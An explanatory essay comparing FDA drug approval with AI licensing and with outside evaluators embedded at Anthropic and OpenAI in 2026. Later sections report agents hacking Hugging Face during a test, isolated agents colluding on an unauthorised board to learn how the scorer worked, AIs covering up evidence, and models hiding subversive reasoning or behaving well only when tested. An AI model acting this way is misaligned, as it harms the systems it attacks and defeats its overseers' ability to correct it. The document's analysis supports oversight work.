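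Kelsey and two colleagues found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, wondered whether the drug seemed harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey thought the company's claims were too glowing for its evidence, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, mostly testimonials. She asked for proper clinical studies.

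Kelsey could delay the drug without approving or rejecting it by calling the application incomplete. Barbara Moulton, a former FDA medical officer, pointed out this option, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Kelsey used it on November 10, just before the 60 days ran out. Each time Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found it inadequate and the company had to try again.

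Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for long periods. She asked Merrell to question its researchers, who found several more cases. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had already seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could harm an adult's nerves, nobody knew what nine months might do to a fetus. She asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but wouldn't run a study.

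Merrell told FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey that it wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and complained to her superiors, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because it might cause birth defects. Thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies abroad, many of them born with missing or shortened limbs.

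Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects, and later said the news surprised her. The 1938 act did not require her to foresee the harm or to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, which she would have had no evidence for until the babies were born.

But the act didn't guarantee the outcome either. A reviewer who trusted the European sales record could have let the drug through in 60 days. Warsh (2018) adds that the story of one woman against a corporation leaves out the team and the new professional standards it was applying. The procedure also helped, since any one of the three reviewers could hold up a drug by objecting, and the letters went out under the medical officer's own signature. Carmen Segarra may have been just as stubborn at the New York Fed, but her finding had no effect once her superiors rejected it.

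Kelsey had no control over what Merrell did before sale. The company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for trials, and told some of them not to bother much with records. Until 1962, the FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors. It eventually traced injuries in about ten babies in the United States to these samples, and in at least seven more to pills from abroad. The 1962 amendments and the rules that followed closed this gap by requiring companies to submit safety evidence before they first test a drug on people.

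### Fixing the test in advance

Today a company starts with animal tests, then gives the drug to a small group of people, usually healthy ones, to check for basic toxicity. Larger trials in patients then test whether the drug works and what other effects it has. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the regulator sees these trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company. This makes it harder for the company to conceal a trial afterwards.

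Before each main trial, the company must write a protocol that names the result it will count as success. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each measure of success has an independent 5% chance of making it look effective by luck. A company that tries ten measures and reports the best has a 40% chance of being able to present the drug as effective. If it has to name one measure beforehand, the chance stays at 5%.

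The company then submits its results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials. Kelsey later led a group that inspected clinics, after the agency found researchers who kept poor records or invented results.

Approval also gives companies a reason to behave well after a drug goes on sale, because they need the same regulator to approve the next one. This doesn't always work, since a company that has won approval has much less to gain by finishing the follow-up studies it promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 31% of their promised follow-up studies five years later.

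### The antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

FDA reviewers and prescribing doctors can see very different evidence about the same drug. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, identified 74 studies of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files and searched for each one in medical journals. They found no publication for 23 of the studies (31%).

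The FDA judged 38 of the 74 studies positive, and journals published all but one of them. The other 36 were negative or questionable. Companies left 22 of those unpublished and presented 11 as successes, usually by highlighting a more favorable result than the one named in the protocol. Only three were published as unsuccessful. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive.

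If the 11 misleading articles had reported their results accurately, 37 of the 51 published studies (73%) would have been positive, which would have closed only about half of this gap. The rest came from unpublished studies, and for patients it makes no difference whether companies failed to submit them or journals turned them down. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell which had happened.

The FDA avoided this bias because companies had to register their trials with it before knowing the results. Its reviewers could therefore get a more accurate answer without being more honest than the journals' editors. The drugs beat a placebo on average in the FDA's data, but the effect reported in the journals was about a third larger.

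Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half had failed, and journals reported 47% of the failures accurately, up from 11% among the older drugs. By then the law required companies to register trials publicly and post results, which probably helped, though four drugs are a small sample and the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

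An AI company's report on its own model resembles a journal article more than an FDA file. The company can truthfully describe the tests it includes and leave out the ones that went badly, or run a test several times and report only the best attempt. An outside evaluator can't find a missing test by reading the published report more carefully, so they need the list of planned tests, fixed in advance, and every result.

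### Bad approvals and slow ones

Complete data didn't protect people from Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients the next year, 20 of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 of those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen might protect the heart. This was possible, since aspirin protects the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. The journal article on the trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks, but the FDA had data on all of them.

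The FDA couldn't order a new warning label for Vioxx, so it had to negotiate one with Merck, which took until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Projecting from studies, a team led by David Graham, an FDA safety officer, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order safety labels. An AI regulator that could block a release but had only weak powers afterwards would have the same problem the FDA had with Vioxx.

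Regulators can also misjudge the evidence they have. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis with more data found that a high dose slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them.

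The FDA approved Biogen's drug aducanumab on a different measure after the main one gave conflicting results, and three of the agency's advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen, including writing a joint briefing for the advisers. The agency's defenders could say that patients had almost no alternatives, and another amyloid drug slowed decline a little in a 2022 trial. Even so, the change of measure was uncomfortably close to what happened in the antidepressant articles. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

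Fees from drug companies now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug reviews. The fees came with deadlines for the agency's decisions. In a 2008 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected the data but stood by their conclusion.

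Patients also suffer if a good drug arrives late. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means that 10,000 people die who could have been saved. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because everyone can see the victims of a bad approval, but few families will ever know that a delay killed a relative. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm and found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. He estimated that consumers lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on medicines, even after counting the money they saved by not buying useless drugs.

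Peltzman's critics replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that other countries had one too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Tighter rules may therefore explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it. Peltzman also inferred a drug's value from its sales, assuming that doctors soon learn which drugs work. But when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found more than 1,000 ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years.

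*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) goes further than Peltzman and argues that the FDA does more harm than good. Part of its evidence is that doctors freely prescribe approved drugs for uses the agency has never reviewed. This is a reasonable argument against requiring proof for every use, but a weaker one against requiring any proof at all, because those drugs have already passed safety tests.

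### Why a model is harder to approve

A drug is a fixed molecule, so a regulator can learn something about the next patient from the experience of a thousand others. But developers change AI models after release, and customers retrain them or connect them to tools that let them do more. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes would make a model "new" and send it back to the regulator. Counting every change would bring the regulator more applications than it could handle, while counting only new training runs would cause it to miss dangerous modifications.

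A drug company also says what its drug is for. This difference from AI is slightly smaller than it looks, because doctors can prescribe a drug for uses the regulator hasn't reviewed. But a doctor still has to decide that the drug suits the patient, whereas anyone can use a chatbot without such approval.

Drug regulators mostly know where to look for harm, such as in the liver or the heart, but nobody has a comparable list of likely harms for a new AI model. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety testing to the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in real use, while a pill has the same chemistry in both.

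Trials can also miss rare harms. If 3,000 random trials produce no harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a mild side effect, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could pass the same test and still misbehave in up to 100,000 of them. AI tests are cheap enough to run millions of times, which helps with ordinary failures but doesn't help much if the danger comes from a use that no tester has thought of.

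A drug that fails usually does no harm on the shelf, but an AI model can do harm before its release if a thief steals its weights or its agents attack someone during a test. The thalidomide samples are therefore a closer parallel than the application that Kelsey held up. The power to block sales did not protect the women who received samples, so Congress moved the first check to before human testing. An AI law could likewise require evidence of safety before a large training run, or before a company lets a powerful model act on its internal network. Cloud providers' records could help enforce the training rule, as Carpenter and Ezell also note.

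### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Supporters of licensing care most about the evidence that approval would force companies to produce. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It adds that big technology firms can budget for fines, whereas a company that can't enter the market earns nothing. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends seriously considering approval for frontier models, but says the government should first build the capacity for it.

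It seems right to improve the tests before requiring approval. An agency without good tests would have to refuse every model or approve some on weak evidence, which would reassure people without good reason. Carpenter and Ezell, who are not campaigning for licensing, think that trying out other AI rules and improving the tests could make licensing more workable.

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release AI models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A draft gave the government 90 days to review each model. Trump withdrew it hours before the planned signing, after David Sacks warned that it would slow innovation (eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to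 Vet Powerful AI Models*). The order he signed on June 2 allowed up to a month for vetting, as Fortune reported, and described the process as voluntary.

Libertarian critics fear that officials would misuse a veto. The Cato Institute argued in July that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that this is especially dangerous when the product can write political speech. It also noted that when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House invoked export rules, even though the order was supposedly voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. It says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but declined to publish it.

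Cato's worry about favouritism is a strong objection to a licensing law, but it is at least as strong an objection to an unpublished process. The 1962 amendments list the grounds on which officials can refuse a drug, give them 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and let the company appeal to a federal court. If the White House quietly discourages a company from releasing a model, the company may have no written decision to appeal against.

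Licensing could also protect the largest developers from competition, since they can best afford the tests. An AI law could reduce this problem by covering only the few most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. But regulators would have to update that threshold regularly, as with any limit on computing power.

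## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's agents broke in between July 11 and 13, while the company was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

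METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

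### Six days to read 70,000 messages

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the investigation. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three had spent six eight-hour days only reading, each would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute to get through them all.

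They gave much of the reading instead to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also described a lack of good ways to understand what many AIs are doing when they work together.

The findings may still be right, because a person can check any message that an AI reader flags, but important messages that it misses are hard to find. Suppose 50 of the 70,000 items contain the important evidence and the AI readers flag 40 of them. If a person then reads 1,000 of the remaining items at random, they have about a 13% chance of finding any of the other ten. The investigation is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of what they didn't do.

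The records may also be incomplete. In October METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It said companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect their security systems.

### What Anthropic gave METR

On September 12, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic grew more open as the talks went on, according to a person quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

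Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning their internal design. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak the architecture, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when a question depends on it.

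METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. It makes sense to try out an evaluator before trusting it with secrets, but an evaluator that hopes for more access also has a reason not to annoy the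 company during the trial.

### Four contracts at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". They are Apollo Research and Transluce, research organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings; and METR, which now works with both OpenAI and its rival.

| Evaluator | Task | Time and people | Main limits |
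|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, announced in October 2026 | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months | OpenAI selects interviewees; staff statements need confirmation; OpenAI can request redactions |
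| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; access and resources by agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
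| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its actions and the alerts it set off. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test but not on what it will cover.

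Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, cover what employees say in the most detail. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The attestation rule protects both OpenAI and readers from rumours. But a witness matters most when there is no written record, and in that case OpenAI decides whether the public hears the claim. Readers also cannot learn much from a refusal, since OpenAI might refuse because the claim is false, confidential, or true but embarrassing.

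OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. Evaluators approached by anyone else have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says Apollo and the other evaluators can ask to speak to more people. That helps if they already know whom they want to interview, but it does little for an employee who has seen something worrying and wants to talk about it without the company knowing.

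OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most open account of the terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Other evaluators could easily publish the same information, which would discourage companies from refusing requests unreasonably.

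Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints directly to it. A bad finding would therefore reach people who can halt a release, even if the public never saw the evidence.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The worst problems may appear in those models, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. OpenAI could also delay the publication of an unwelcome finding by delaying the model's release.

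### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. An investigator who can read ordinary conversations may find problems she wouldn't have known to ask about.

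Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord but didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mother Jones was harsher, calling the arrangement "a far cry" from OpenAI's stated goal of public transparency. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its criticism rests mostly on the published terms, which anyone can check.

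OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said it needs to balance access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's worry about security has some basis. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and gave METR much wider access, so security concerns can't fully explain OpenAI's terms.

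The agreements fall short of what Altman promised, though OpenAI may still deliver it. OpenAI and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI's terms are no broader by then, it will be hard to keep calling the agreements a first step.

### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

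METR's study of Anthropic shows what deep access can achieve and how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic arranged the study earlier in the year, before Amodei's pledge, and it is separate from the six embedded evaluators' work. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

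METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. In its report, published on November 5, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If both estimates are right, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

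The main measurement came from an index that combines scores on many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speedup.

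In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate into equal gains for the company. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole project is finished only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

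METR said its estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low, because progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR found no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

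Outsiders could hardly have discovered the acceleration from released models. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models alone were consistent with a pace that had barely changed apart from one jump. Only the unreleased models' scores ruled that out. METR could not have published those scores under a contract like Transluce's with OpenAI.

### The evidence that readers can't see

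Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the cuts are hard to describe without revealing the removed information. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

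uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, includes METR's own warning about the result. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thinks ideal. Readers who doubt the estimate can't work through the evidence and reach their own, which is how scientists would normally settle such a disagreement.

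Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he justified them by saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

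The second reason is a good one for hiding a technique that a rival could copy, but a weaker one for hiding evidence that shows how fast Anthropic is moving without revealing its methods. Mowshowitz says the cuts included METR's analysis of obstacles to further progress, so readers are least able to check METR's conclusion about those obstacles, which is one of those it was least sure of.

There are some reasons to trust METR here. Its researchers hadn't expected much acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, it concluded that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

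The November finding, by contrast, is a poor test of whether Anthropic would tolerate bad news, because a company about to sell shares may not mind the public hearing that its products are improving twice as fast. A second team could provide a better check by studying the same unredacted evidence and publishing whether it agreed, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Readers would still have to trust someone, but two teams working separately would be less likely to make the same mistake.

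The newer agreement between Anthropic and METR should also help because it limits redactions to narrow categories, though how much will depend on how Anthropic interprets those categories. If Anthropic still treats the details of training as secret, the next report could have many of the same gaps.

It is also unclear what the finding obliges Anthropic to do. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the study alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy. METR can argue publicly that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic wrote the policy and decides how to apply it.

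### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

All three later criticised the November agreements. They said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had seen outside evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access. He wrote that "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

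Former employees may resent the company that dismissed them, and a company has to be able to protect its secrets. The researchers' criticism of the contracts doesn't show that their dismissals were unfair. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff have learned that helping an outside investigation can end in dismissal. Mowshowitz expects this to discourage others from speaking.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a list of what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission. Cautious employees could then speak freely about anything on the list, and the company could still punish real leaks. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect people who want to raise something that isn't on the list.

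### Few evaluators, and who pays them

METR has gone further than most auditors to avoid depending on the companies it examines. It says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, AI companies give it extensive free use of their models, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Transluce and its staff also take no payment for the pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

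METR is funded independently, so no developer can cut off its money, but a developer can end its access, which METR can't get anywhere else. An evaluator that loses access also loses much of its value to donors and the public, so it has some reason to choose carefully which disputes to have with developers.

Goodfire has a closer commercial connection. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. That is to its credit, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which may be useful without being oversight.

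There are also very few people who can do this work. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, apart from its leaders, so the six people at Anthropic are equal to about a quarter of that number. To keep secrets from spreading, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. That is sensible, but it means the six can't easily ask their colleagues for help.

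Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He prefers the arrangement to having none, but points out that Anthropic compares it to bank examination, and large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week, because companies so rarely allow this voluntarily. The two views are compatible. Krell also proposes that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable, which would address his complaint.

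Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that, before the embedded programmes, outside evaluators often had little time and limited access to models and information, all of which can make their work less rigorous. They also noted that evaluators had no common way to describe how much access they had been given, which leaves the meaning of OpenAI's phrase "deep access" unclear.

### What a clean result would mean

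Even an evaluator with enough staff and full access might miss a dangerous model. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

One clear example would disprove any of the first three claims, but no number of clean results can fully prove them. How strongly a clean record supports them depends mostly on the last claim. Suppose a model has tried to subvert its developers 20 times. If monitoring catches half of such attempts, the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in a million. If it catches only one in twenty, the chance is 36%, so a clean record provides very little evidence.

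This calculation also assumes that each attempt has a separate chance of being caught. A model that has found one way to hide its reasoning will probably use it again, so monitoring might miss the twentieth attempt for the same reason it missed the first. Evaluators therefore need to test the monitoring, for example by planting misbehaviour and checking whether it is detected.

A model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic says evaluators need to understand how tests can fail in this way when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Evaluators working inside the company can look for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, which an outsider given a finished model for a fortnight can't do. But neither the tests nor the records will show bad behaviour that occurs only in circumstances that haven't arisen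 yet.

### How much assurance the contracts give

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for comparing outside checks. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

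These placements are judgments based on the published terms, not official ratings. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit level 1 fairly well, as does METR's work there, which may go deep but begins with a single training run. Apollo comes closer to level 2 because it has four months and can look at training and internal use as well as test results, but OpenAI's control over interviews and staff statements keeps it from fully meeting that level. Goodfire's contract doesn't really belong on the scale, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers.

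METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks like level 2. It covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models, and METR doesn't need permission to publish. But the arrangement is a long way from level 4. If Anthropic wanted to deceive METR, it could keep a project off the systems the six evaluators can see, as Iraq kept its calutrons out of the buildings inspectors visited.

More evaluators would make that kind of deception harder, but they would still be there only with Anthropic's permission. Resident examiners in banks can stay after an unwelcome finding because they are there by law. Anthropic could offer some of the same protection by giving METR a fixed term that the company can't cut short, whatever METR publishes.

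## The White House accord and the laws that require outside checks

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. On September 29, 2026, six companies promised President Trump they would submit to some kind of outside review. Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. (Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but didn't sign.

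The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
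- An independent committee of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and still keep its commitments.

The promises became a little more specific on December 3, when officials met the companies again. CNA (2026) lists the dates the White House announced. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

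Setting dates helps, because in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But hiring an auditor is easier than agreeing on what the auditor may see and publish, which the milestones announced in December don't cover. OpenAI took nine weeks after Altman's pledge to announce agreements with evaluators, and the arguments since have been about those terms.

### "Morally binding"

No court can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", although Madison's Constitution was meant to avoid depending on officials' morals. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This case for trusting a person has the weakness that Hume saw in the British crown, because it depends on who holds the office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor may be neither strong nor smart.

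The administration wants to promote American AI, and according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favor of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". Its better argument is that a voluntary accord can start at once and the signatories can revise it without waiting for Congress. The accord also extends a promise of outside review to companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg called it a starting point, and its text says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

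Critics question how strict or clear the controls are, and note that they don't seem to apply to the rest of the industry. The approach isn't new. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when their models were much weaker.

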